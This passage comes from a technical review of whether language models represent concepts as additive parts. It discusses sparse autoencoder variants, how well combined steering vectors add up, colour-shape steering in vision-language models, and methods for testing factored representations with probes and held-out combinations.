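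An autoencoder could fail because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. To separate these causes, the researchers kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They then measured the correlation between each concept's true strength and the strength of its best-matching latent. The correlation was roughly 0.15 to 0.4 with either encoder, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for classical dictionary learning, so the dictionary was the main problem.

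The TopK autoencoder was the exception when there were only 100 concepts. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using its dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87. With 5,000 concepts, this advantage disappeared and classical dictionary learning also failed, with average cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 for all the methods. When ten concepts were present, one type of autoencoder activated about 120 latents, of which about one was correct.

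These errors are larger than the preference for pairs would explain, since even an equal mixture of two concepts would score about 0.71. The experiment shows that autoencoders can fail on new combinations, but not that conjunction latents are the cause.

It's also unclear how much of this applies to language models, whose concepts don't have random directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on a standard set of text classification tasks using Gemma-2-2B. The ranking matched their expectations, with 95.8 per cent accuracy for classical dictionary learning, 95.6 for a linear probe and 94.6 for a TopK autoencoder. But the differences are small, and the tasks don't keep any combinations out of training. The researchers note that no public benchmark keeps combinations of concepts in natural text out of training.

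### Latents that disappear when an adjective is added

If latents stood for separate parts, describing an object in more detail should add latents without removing any. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel." They compared the latents active at the noun's tokens with and without the adjectives.

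Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share rose with more adjectives. The pattern was similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In artificial data, by contrast, large enough autoencoders represented two features together with latents close to the union of those for each alone, as expected.

One possible explanation is that a conjunction latent, such as one for "yellow shovel", could replace the latent for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that this kind of absorption explains most of the loss, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. They also doubt that accidental overlap between directions is enough to explain it. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, most of these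 had fallen to around zero, and few had a strongly negative input, so the adjective doesn't seem to have suppressed them directly.

Part of the loss may come from real changes in the model's representations. A noun's representation could depend partly on its adjective, just as a word's representation interacts with its grammatical class in Houghton and colleagues' results. The adjective also separates "shovel" from "a", so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off. Losing that latent counts the same as losing one for tools. The results are therefore strong evidence against reading the active latents as a list of an object's properties, but weaker evidence about whether the model adds those properties together.

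### A decoder that multiplies latents

An ordinary autoencoder can only add its latents' directions. If a combination has an interaction residual, the autoencoder must ignore it or give the combination its own latent. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added a third option by including products of latents in the decoder:

reconstruction = constant + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + (products of three latents)

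Here zᵢ is the strength of latent i and aᵢ is its direction. The vector bᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active, so it can represent their interaction. For example, "Starbucks" activates one latent for "star" and another for "coffee", and the product term adds something that neither latent contributes alone. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE therefore builds all the interaction vectors from a small number of shared directions, typically 64, which makes the autoencoder for GPT-2 only about 3 per cent larger.

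Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary autoencoders in four language models, using three autoencoder designs. For each property, such as a text's language or topic, they picked the single best latent and measured how well it identified the property. The average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 8 points higher with PolySAE. For GPT-2 it rose from about 66 to 78, but for TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B only from 67.7 to 68.4.

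PolySAE's gains suggest that single latents became more useful, but not that the products capture much of the interaction in the models. An ordinary autoencoder is a PolySAE with the products set to zero, so adding the products should allow a better reconstruction. Yet PolySAE had a lower reconstruction error in only three of the twelve comparisons.

The products don't simply record which latents often occur together, since the strength of an interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often its two latents were active at once. The 0.82 that Koromilas and colleagues report for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's latents is a weak comparison, because covariance is itself a measure of joint activity. The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 interactions by how well each matched the combined meaning of its two latents. About 12 per cent, or roughly 8,400, scored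 above 0.9.

In a steering test, PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" led GPT-2 to write "Keystone XL", a pipeline, while an ordinary autoencoder's directions led it to write "Trans Mountain pipeline". But the researchers added only the two latents' own directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and left out the interaction vector. The result is evidence that PolySAE finds better directions for the parts, but it doesn't show what the interaction contributes. The researchers also didn't hold out any pairs of latents from training to test whether the decoder could predict a new combination.

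### Groups of directions

PolySAE keeps one direction per latent. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that a single direction is the wrong unit for concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as the circle of months. If an autoencoder can use only one latent to describe each point on a circle, with an error of at most a tenth of the radius, each latent covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the circle needs 32 latents. The number of latents grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks, and it grows faster for concepts with more dimensions.

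Two directions at right angles, and their opposites, are enough to reconstruct any activation in a plane if two latents can be active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the L1 penalty still favours adding more directions. Suppose the penalty is λ per unit of strength and the activation is (0.8, 0.6). With latents along the two axes, the total loss is lowest when each strength is reduced by λ, which leaves an error of (λ, λ). A new latent along the diagonal has a dot product of √2λ with this error, so adding a small amount of it reduces the reconstruction loss by √2λ per unit of strength and increases the penalty by only λ. Adding a latent in any other direction in the plane, apart from the axes, also lowers the average loss. The same incentive favours "red square" over "red" and "square". The proof applies only to the L1 penalty, so it doesn't show that TopK autoencoders must behave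 this way.

SASA replaces single latents with groups of directions. The version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions, and 20 groups can be active at once. Sparsity applies to the choice of groups, so using more directions within an active group does not count toward this limit. A separate penalty discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions within each group.

In Mistral 7B, one SASA group contained all twelve months, arranged in a ring in calendar order. An earlier autoencoder for the same model had spread the months over many latents. The twelve most important latents that responded to month names accounted for only 28 per cent of the activity, while the two most important SASA groups accounted for 67 per cent.

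Dalili and Mahdavi also compared SASA with three ordinary designs on GPT-2, using dictionaries with the same number of directions. "Families" here are ten sets of related concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

| Measure | Best ordinary autoencoder | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption within families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
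| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The third measure was how well a trained classifier could tell which member of a family was present, using the one group, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected the family. SASA's advantage shows that its groups keep more of a family's values together. This may explain the lower interpretability score, since a group with many values is harder to describe in one sentence.

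However, a group that holds the ring of months still mixes the category ("month") with the position in it ("second"). One of the GPT-2 groups responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. Such a group might represent each word as the sum of a position vector and a category vector, or it might have an unrelated vector for every word. SASA doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher would still have to fit the additive model inside the group and test it on held-out combinations.

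The theory behind SASA is also narrower than its use in language models. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the best solution puts a whole concept into one group, but only when the concept's values fill a sphere evenly and no other concept is present in the same activation.

### When the factors are known in advance

Both remedies still have to discover the factors from activations. The problem is much easier if researchers know the factors and can label examples, because a small share of the pairs can determine a whole additive table. The labels also remove the incentive to merge "red" with "square", because they fix each object's description before training starts.

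*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) applies this idea to autoencoders. Researchers specify the concepts in advance, and training learns only the decoder, which turns concepts into activations. The method therefore needs no L1 penalty, and researchers do not have to guess afterwards what each latent means. Prior knowledge also helped in other studies. Using the true directions raised accuracy to 97 per cent in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, and methods trained on labelled swaps did better than sparse autoencoders on RAVEL.

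Labels can mislead researchers by producing a vector for a factor that the model doesn't represent separately. Suppose a model stores each of the 15 coloured shapes along its own direction, at right angles to the others. Averaging the red objects still produces a vector for "red", averaging the blue ones produces a vector for "blue", and the additive table has an R-squared of 0.43. But if we subtract "blue" from a blue square and add "red", the result contains two thirds of the "blue square" direction and only one third of the "red square" direction.

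An incomplete list of factors causes a different error. If the list omits size, which the model also represents, and most of the large objects in the data are red, the fitted vector for "red" will include some of "large". Adding that vector to the representation of a small blue square would change the size as well as the colour, even though the model stores the two separately.

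## Whether steering adds up when several factors change at once

If a model stores two factors as separate parts of a sum, and its later layers respond to each part separately, then changing both factors should have the same effect as changing each one alone and adding the results. Let h be an activation, v and w two steering vectors, and "score" any number that measures the model's output, such as how strongly it favours one next word over another. The prediction is

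score(h + v + w) − score(h) = [score(h + v) − score(h)] + [score(h + w) − score(h)]

A researcher can steer several factors at once by adding their vectors, but the effects of those vectors do not necessarily add. The effects add exactly for every pair of vectors if the score used to measure them is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. The later layers of a transformer are not linear, so the effects can add only approximately, or only for some vectors.

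### Overlapping vectors and nonlinear layers

Two steering vectors can interfere with each other when they overlap. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46.

For example, let "concise" be (1, 0) and "expert" be (−0.45, 0.89), and suppose the model reads each tone along the direction that steers it. The two vectors sum to (0.55, 0.89). The dot product of this sum with each vector is 0.55, so each tone gets only 55 per cent of the intended push. If the cosine between the vectors were 0.46 instead of −0.45, each tone would get 146 per cent.

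The effects still add in this example. "Expert" alone lowers the reading for "concise" by 0.45, so applying both vectors gives a reading of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Overlap therefore gives each vector a side effect, which a researcher can measure beforehand and correct. Multiplying both vectors by 1.82 brings both readings back to 1, but it also makes the total change 1.82 times as large, and large changes tend to make the text incoherent.

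*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) has a theorem about this case. Under its assumptions, two trait vectors can work together if their dot product is zero or positive, but if it is negative, at least one trait always fails. However, the theorem varies only the second vector's strength and keeps the first at its original strength. Raising both strengths, as in the example, avoids this failure.

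Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, found that the side effects of steering can be predictable. They steered a language model with vectors for personality traits and had another model score its answers from 0 to 100. Without steering, the answers scored 2.8 for carelessness. Two vectors for other traits raised this score by 0.7 and 7.7 points when used separately. Using both raised it by 8.4 points, to 11.2, which is exactly the sum of the separate increases. The two intended traits also scored the same as when each was steered alone.

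Nonlinear later computation is harder to correct for, as the month problems that Arora and colleagues studied show. Suppose an event from January to March lasts as long as one that starts in May, and the model must name the month when the second event ends. The answer is July. Changing January to February makes the answer June, and changing March to April makes it August. Each change on its own should lower the model's score for "July", so adding the two effects predicts a very low score, even though the answer is July again when both months change.

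When Arora and colleagues removed the interaction between the first two months at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the three-way interaction that carries the answer didn't form in later layers. The interactions between the other pairs of months were also well organised, but removing them hardly changed the model's accuracy. An interaction in the activations therefore doesn't always affect the output.

Whether effects appear to add also depends on the score used to measure them. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the vector for "careless" raised the score from 2.8 to 83.8 at normal strength, but only to 96.2 at double strength, because the score can't exceed 100. For "nervous", going from normal to double strength added more than going from zero to normal. Since doubling a single vector doesn't double its effect on this scale, two vectors can fail to add, and that alone doesn't show that their factors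 interact.

### Adding vectors for style, language and length

Results for plain addition are mixed. Feng and colleagues found that adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised a model's scores for both extraversion and agreeableness on an adapted personality questionnaire. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown had less success with a wider range of traits in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026). They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions and a formal tone, and used up to four at once in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

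Researchers tried four ways of combining steering vectors for different traits. One made the vectors orthogonal before adding them, another added each vector at a different layer, and the other two took averages. All four weakened the traits, by at least 15 per cent even with only two vectors, and the methods that kept the traits stronger made the text less coherent. Averaging two vectors at their usual strengths halves each one, so some weakening is expected with those methods. But the traits also weakened when the vectors were orthogonal, which suggests that overlap wasn't the only cause.

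Some of these vectors were weak even when used alone. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest preferences to produce this way. Many vectors also weakened when Subbiah and colleagues used them on summaries and emails instead of the short questions used to make them.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they used the wrong layers and strengths. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and made a steering vector for each of several output languages and one for conciseness. They gave all the vectors the same length, then tried each at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest of these layers and almost never worked at the latest, whatever the strength. Conciseness steering worked best at a somewhat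 later layer than language steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

With these settings, a model could answer an English question briefly in another language. The combined score measured whether the answer was in the right language, how much shorter it was than usual, and whether it was relevant. It was the harmonic mean of these three measures, which is low if any one of them is low. On average, steering generally scored lower than asking the model for a short answer in that language, and the results varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores for most languages, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst. One of the successful examples is a German answer about vaccination that is short and relevant but ungrammatical.

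The language and conciseness vectors were nearly orthogonal in most layers, with a slightly positive cosine similarity in the late ones. Combining vectors tended to reduce success most for languages whose vectors were furthest from orthogonal to the other attribute's vector. Kang and colleagues call this preliminary support for the idea that vectors must be orthogonal to combine well.

Overlap may not explain these results. It appeared mainly in late layers, but the researchers added both vectors in earlier layers. A positive cosine should strengthen both attributes, as in the "casual" and "empathetic" case. The overlap was also greatest for languages that the models split into more tokens. Because the conciseness measure counts tokens, an answer in such a language may look less concise even when its content is the same.

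### Strengths that depend on the context

A fixed strength can also be wrong because the model's state changes as it writes. Once an answer is already in German, for example, it may need little further push towards German. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the steering directions fixed but let their strengths vary. For each attribute and layer, a small trained function called a gate sets

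strength = w · h + b

where h is the current activation, and w and b are learned. With two attributes, the model adds both directions, each multiplied by its own gate's strength. Gurgurov and colleagues first trained the gates separately, then trained them further with both active, so that each could adjust to changes made by the other.

They tested nine models on 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behavioural directions, such as formal, funny or serious. The table shows the average scores, which are again harmonic means.

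| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Rotation (ORBIT) | 48.2 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Second gate retrained with the first active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates also lowered scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests less than constant steering strengths did. Two Llama models averaged 70.7 per cent without steering, 63.9 per cent with a pair of jointly trained gates, and 41.6 per cent with a pair of constant strengths.

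The constant-strength method in this comparison applied the same strength at every layer, so its low score doesn't fairly measure what Kang and colleagues' choice of layers can achieve. Joint training also had an advantage over separate training because its examples showed both attributes together, so some of the improvement from 64.8 to 82.5 may come from practice on the right combinations.

The steering directions were already nearly orthogonal, so overlap between them can't explain most of the difficulty. Ghasemi and colleagues designed ORBIT to deal with overlap by rotating the activation towards a combined target instead of adding vectors to it. ORBIT did better than addition in their own tests, but here it did no better than constant strengths, perhaps because there was little overlap to correct.

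In Llama-3.1-8B, training the gates together made them act more strongly at the same time. It also reduced how often their strengths had the same sign, from 71 per cent of the layers and tokens to 39 per cent, so in most cases one gate added its direction while the other subtracted its own. The directions were unchanged, but the best strength for each depended on the other. Joint training works by adapting to this interaction between the two interventions.

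### How much of a joint effect is additive

Steering scores show whether a combination worked, but not how closely its effect matched the sum of the separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured that match in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took one token's activation at one layer and found the 16 most active latents of a sparse autoencoder. They removed some of these latents' contributions from the activation, left the rest of it unchanged, and ran the remaining layers to see how the model's output changed.

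There are 65,536 ways to keep or remove 16 contributions. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues tried 384 of them, using 256 to fit an additive model with a constant and one effect per latent, and 128 to test it. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the output that the additive model leaves unexplained. It is the counterpart of the interaction's share in the additive model of activations, but it applies to what the language model does with the activation. The residual is zero if the rest of the computation is linear plus a constant over the tested activations.

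Suppose there are only two latents, and the score is 0 with neither, 2 with the first, 1 with the second and 5 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 3 for both, which is 2 less than the actual score. The best additive fit to all four scores gives −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5, each off by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared distances of the scores from their mean add up to 14, so the residual is 1/14, or about 0.07. The residual can therefore be small even when measuring each effect alone and adding them gives a large error.

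Ma and colleagues tested three models on six tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, recalling a fact and copying a name. Across the 18 pairs of model and task, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Individual effects therefore explained more than 90 per cent of the variation for a typical prompt.

That result might not be specific to the latents, because later layers could respond almost linearly to any set of directions. To check, Ma and colleagues split the same total into 16 different contributions by randomly rotating the axes within the space spanned by the original ones. The latents had a lower median residual than the rotated axes in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the rotated axes. In other settings the difference was tiny. When Mistral compared two numbers, the medians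 were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the latents did better than the typical rotation on only 54 per cent of prompts.

So the latents are usually better units than arbitrary directions for predicting joint effects, but the model doesn't necessarily treat 16 factors separately. If a single latent had almost all the effect, the output would depend almost entirely on whether that latent was present. An additive model always fits a single yes-or-no effect perfectly, however nonlinear the later layers are. Rotation would spread the latent over many contributions, and the same nonlinearity would then appear as interaction. Some of the latents' advantage could come from this concentration of the effect.

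The residual also depends on the layer and on the size of the change. Residuals were generally larger in early layers, often between 0.1 and 0.3, and usually fell with depth. They fell for rotated axes as well, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer nonlinear layers left. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected for a smooth function, which is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Gentle steering should therefore add up better than strong steering.

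Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions in every setting. Ma and colleagues measured this with rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the combinations by strength of effect. Its average rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The pairwise model has 120 extra terms, so they also tried 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three latents. The pairwise terms did better in all 18 settings.

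### Adding many steering vectors at once

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added vectors instead of removing existing contributions. They used 16 published steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, each added to a different layer. They chose these vectors because the associated latents tend to be active when the model correctly answers questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions, fitting the effects to half of the combinations and testing on the rest.

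| Measure | Individual effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation unexplained | 0.642 | 0.389 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Ordering error | 0.144 | 0.061 |

The ordering error counts pairs of combinations that the model ranks in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs with larger differences. Individual effects explained only about 36 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so they are a poor guide to which vectors to combine. Adding the effects of pairs of vectors explained a good deal more, but still left over a third of the variation unexplained.

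Several differences from the first experiment could explain the drop. A vector added at layer 12 changes the activations that a vector at layer 20 is added to. The total change is also probably larger and less natural than removing part of an existing activation. Accuracy is a coarser measure than the score for a word, because a question counts as right or wrong even if the model's preference has barely moved. In a separate run with fewer combinations, the residual was 0.26 for six vectors and 0.78 for all sixteen, although it didn't rise at every step.

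The benefit of modelling pairs also varied by subject. The pairwise model ranked combinations worse than the additive one in four of the 14 subjects (economics, engineering, law and mathematics), but in chemistry it raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71. Each subject had only 100 questions, so many apparent interactions may be quirks of individual questions that don't carry over to new combinations.

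The contrast between the two experiments helps explain the earlier results. In OthelloGPT, editing several squares at once worked almost perfectly, but each edit replaced one value the model normally produces with another. Style and tone vectors push an activation further from anything the model would produce by itself.

### Steering coloured shapes

Coloured shapes are the standard illustration of factoring. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tried steering with coloured shapes in models that read both images and text. They made a vector for each of the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. To turn a red square into a blue triangle, they measured how far each image token's activation extended along the "red square" vector, removed that part, and added the same amount along the "blue triangle" vector.

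An attempt succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers made the vectors.

| Source of the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Probe, reduced to ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Average activation | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

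Steering with the probes' directions almost never worked. Savietto and colleagues think the probes had learned shortcuts that separate the training images but don't match what the model uses. But even a perfect probe can steer badly, because the direction that reads a factor from the activations can differ from the direction that changes it. Average activations estimate the second direction more directly.

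The middle row is a partial test of factoring. If colour and shape combine additively, the differences among the 36 objects fit in ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape. Savietto and colleagues kept only the ten dimensions along which the probe vectors varied most, and steering improved greatly in all three models. This is consistent with an additive code, but reducing the number of dimensions can also remove noise, and the ten strongest dimensions may not correspond to colour and shape.

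They interpret the success of averages as a sign that the models bind colour to shape by addition, which the experiment does not establish. Each average came from images of the same object it was used to produce, so the method would also work if "blue triangle" had its own direction, unrelated to the directions for "blue" and "triangle". A better test would have built the vector from blue objects of other shapes and triangles of other colours.

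Their experiment with colours alone comes closer. They made six colour vectors from images of simple shapes and used them on photographs of real objects. In 85 to 96 per cent of cases, steering with average activations changed the colour the models reported. Qwen, for example, described a red rose as blue. A colour vector that works on both squares and roses can't depend much on shape. The cosines between the 36 object vectors also fit a factored code, because they depended mainly on whether two objects shared a colour or a shape, rather than on which colour or shape they shared.

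### Angles that predict mistakes

The drawback of this shared structure is that "purple heart" and "purple star" overlap if each contains the same vector for "purple". Their cosine similarity is 0.5 if the colour and shape vectors are equal in length and at right angles to each other. Savietto and colleagues tested whether such overlap leads to mistakes by asking the models whether an image of up to 40 coloured shapes contained a particular one, such as a purple heart.

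For each image, Savietto and colleagues found the other object whose vector was most similar to that of the object in question. The more similar the two vectors were, the less accurate the models were. The models missed objects that were present, and they reported a purple heart when there was only a purple star and a blue heart. After grouping the images by similarity, the researchers found correlations of −0.69 to −0.97 between similarity and accuracy. Grouping hides the variation between individual images, so these correlations overstate how well similarity predicts any single answer.

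In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to predict which combinations of concepts a language model will get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. For two concepts with one vector each, they measure interference as half the absolute cosine between the vectors. With more vectors, they add up each vector's absolute cosines with the others and divide the largest total by the number of vectors.

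Lu and colleagues first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". The transformers made more mistakes on commands whose parts had overlapping vectors. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations, including command length and how often the parts occurred together in training.

Lu and colleagues then tested questions that need two facts, such as the birth year of the person who wrote *1984*. They took one vector from "Who wrote *1984*?" and another from "When was George Orwell born?", and kept only cases where the model could answer both. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns. The angles were informative only after the researchers subtracted the average activation for each type of prompt,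 which otherwise hid the differences between concepts.

Nonlinear methods can separate a few overlapping features exactly if there is no noise, so overlap doesn't make such mistakes inevitable. Lu and colleagues propose that language models recover features imperfectly and therefore confuse overlapping ones. They didn't test whether changing the angles between feature vectors changes accuracy, so the angle could instead be a sign of something else that makes a question hard, such as how rarely its facts appear in text. Their measure also treats opposite vectors and similar vectors as equally harmful, although they have different effects in steering.

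The method also worked for facts in different languages. Lu and colleagues compared the vector for a fact, taken from an English prompt, with the set of directions along which text in another language varies most. In Llama-3.2-3B, errors were more common when the overlap was greater, in every language they tested. The same was true of the other models, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may store these facts directly in Chinese and so not have to combine a fact with a language.

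## How a claim of factoring can be checked

The seven days of the week, each in a full form ("Monday") and an abbreviated one ("Mon"), give 14 vectors. Suppose researchers claim that a model represents each as a day plus a form. They could offer four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A linear probe reads the day and the form | A linear classifier can find the information in the activations |
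| Sums of day and form vectors fit all 14 vectors | An additive description is possible, if the fit is better than chance |
| A fit to 13 of the vectors predicts the 14th | The additive pattern extends beyond the data used to find it |
| Swapping the day part changes the day in the output and nothing else | Later layers use the day separately from the form |

### Why a good probe is weak evidence

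As Olah points out, a probe can find "red" even in the code with one unit per coloured shape, which has no "red" feature. The probe needs only a weight of 1 on the four units for red shapes and 0 on the rest.

Testing the probe on a new combination would catch this case. If no red triangle appears in training, its unit is never active, so training gives the probe no reason to put any weight on it. The probe then misses red triangles. But this test doesn't catch every case, as four invented vectors show:

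| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (9, 9) | (1, −1) |
| Blue | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The sign of the first number gives the colour and the sign of the second gives the shape, so two linear probes can classify every object. Probes trained without the red circle would still classify it correctly. But the vectors are far from additive. If they were additive, the other three would place the red circle at (1, 1), which is far from its actual position.

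A linear probe classifies a vector correctly if the vector is on the correct side of a boundary, and a vector can move a long way without crossing that boundary. Uselis and colleagues constructed sets of vectors that linear probes classify perfectly but that an additive model fits with an R-squared of only 0.32. They also showed that increasing the number of values per concept doesn't rule out such cases.

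Language model probes can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, asked eight models questions such as whether one English district is far from another and north of it. They trained probes to identify whether a question involved direction, distance, topology (such as sharing a border) or some combination of these. In the Llama and Qwen models, the probes were over 99 per cent accurate even on pairings of values missing from training. But the wording of a question reveals which concepts it involves, so a probe could do this by detecting words such as "north" and "far".

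Probes for the three Mistral models identified the concepts only 53 to 58 per cent of the time, even on an ordinary random split. Radouane and colleagues attribute this to weaker concept encoding. But the words alone identify the concepts, so the cause could instead be technical, such as how the vectors were scaled before the probes were trained.

### Counting the free vectors

An additive model of the 14 day vectors has 8 free vectors: one constant, six for the differences among the seven days, and one for the difference between the two forms. Only six vectors' worth of data remain to test the model. Even when fitted to random vectors, it would have an average R-squared of 7/13, or about 0.54, because subtracting the mean reduces the 8 free vectors to 7 and the 14 day vectors to 13.

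The same score can therefore mean different things for different tables. An R-squared of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance for the days, but it would be good evidence of additive structure for sixty words in four grammatical classes, where random vectors average about 0.26.

R-squared can also be high because one factor accounts for most of the variation. Uselis and colleagues give an artificial example in which the vectors contain no information about the second concept, yet the additive fit has an R-squared of 0.991. They correct for this by whitening the vectors, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and the score falls to 0.564. Whitening doesn't change the score of vectors that are exactly additive, but it gives noisy directions as much weight as the others. To limit this problem, they first keep only the directions their probes use.

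### What the data cannot determine

Even when the fit is perfect, one can add a constant vector to the vectors for all the values of one factor and subtract it from those of another without changing the sums. Uselis and colleagues proved that the vectors are otherwise unique if every combination of values is available and the sums are exact.

This affects claims about angles. In the example with January, February, Monday and Tuesday, the effect of "second" was (1, 0) and the effect of "month" was (0, 1.5). Suppose we add (0, 1) to both order vectors and subtract it from both category vectors. "Second" becomes (1, 1) and "month" becomes (0, 0.5). They still add up to (1, 1.5), but the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71.

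The angle between "second" and "month" is therefore meaningful only under a convention, such as requiring each factor's vectors to sum to zero. Differences within a factor, such as "second" minus "first", are the same under every convention.

Missing combinations can leave the factors' vectors less fully determined. If the data contain only full names for Monday to Friday and only abbreviations for Saturday and Sunday, a fit can't separate the effect of abbreviation from the effect of the weekend. Researchers can check for this before fitting by counting how many independent vectors the available combinations determine. Uselis and colleagues did this for 3,243 images described by 80 adjectives and 80 nouns. Many adjective-noun pairs were missing, but the rest determined all 159 independent vectors.

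Factors that always change together are a harder problem. "Mon" is an abbreviation of "Monday", but it is also shorter. A vector fitted to the difference between the two forms could represent abbreviation, length or a mixture. Testing the vector on days left out of the fitting doesn't help, because the two properties change together in those days too. The researcher needs examples that separate the two properties, such as "May", a full name with only three letters.

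### Predicting combinations left out of the fit

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested additive predictions on several kinds of data. Their sentence data consisted of 2,458 requests, such as one for an adventure film at a particular cinema. Each request had labels for three or four of 47 concepts, such as genre and location. The researchers averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts in the data.

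They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each concept to the remaining combinations, and added the relevant concept vectors to predict the missing combination's vector. They measured the squared distance and the cosine between the predicted and real vectors, and how often the real vector was among the five closest to the prediction. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure 100 times with the labels shuffled.

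| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The predictions were clearly better than the baseline for all three models. Llama had the highest cosine but the smallest improvement over shuffled labels, so the cosine means little without its baseline. The most extreme case was an untrained version of BERT, an older Google language model. Its cosine was 0.9884 with the correct labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, because all of its sentence vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

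This also weakens two of the trends that Guo and colleagues report. They conclude that additivity increases as BERT trains, but the cosine exceeded the shuffled baseline by 0.11 after 20,000 steps and by only 0.04 after two million. They also report a drop in additivity at SBERT's last layer, where the cosine fell from 0.94 to 0.78. The shuffled cosine fell further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between the two was largest at that layer. The top-five measure does show a modest drop, from a peak of 66 per cent in the middle layers to 59 per cent at the end.

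The untrained BERT also ranked the right combination among its top five in 44 per cent of cases, the same rate as after a million training steps. Different concepts usually involve different words, and Trager and colleagues found that even a random network can produce roughly additive vectors when each factor has its own tokens. An untrained network is therefore a useful second baseline, particularly for sentences.

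Another dataset was a seven-by-two grid of vectors for users of a film-rating website, averaged by age group and gender. The additive predictions had a cosine of 0.97 with the real vectors, and the closest vector was the right one 94 per cent of the time. However, the method that produced these vectors scores users and films by adding vectors, which may have encouraged an additive structure. For word2vec, a popular set of word vectors, the cosine was only 0.44 when Guo and colleagues split 278 words into roots and suffixes, such as "weight", "y" and "ly" for "weightily".

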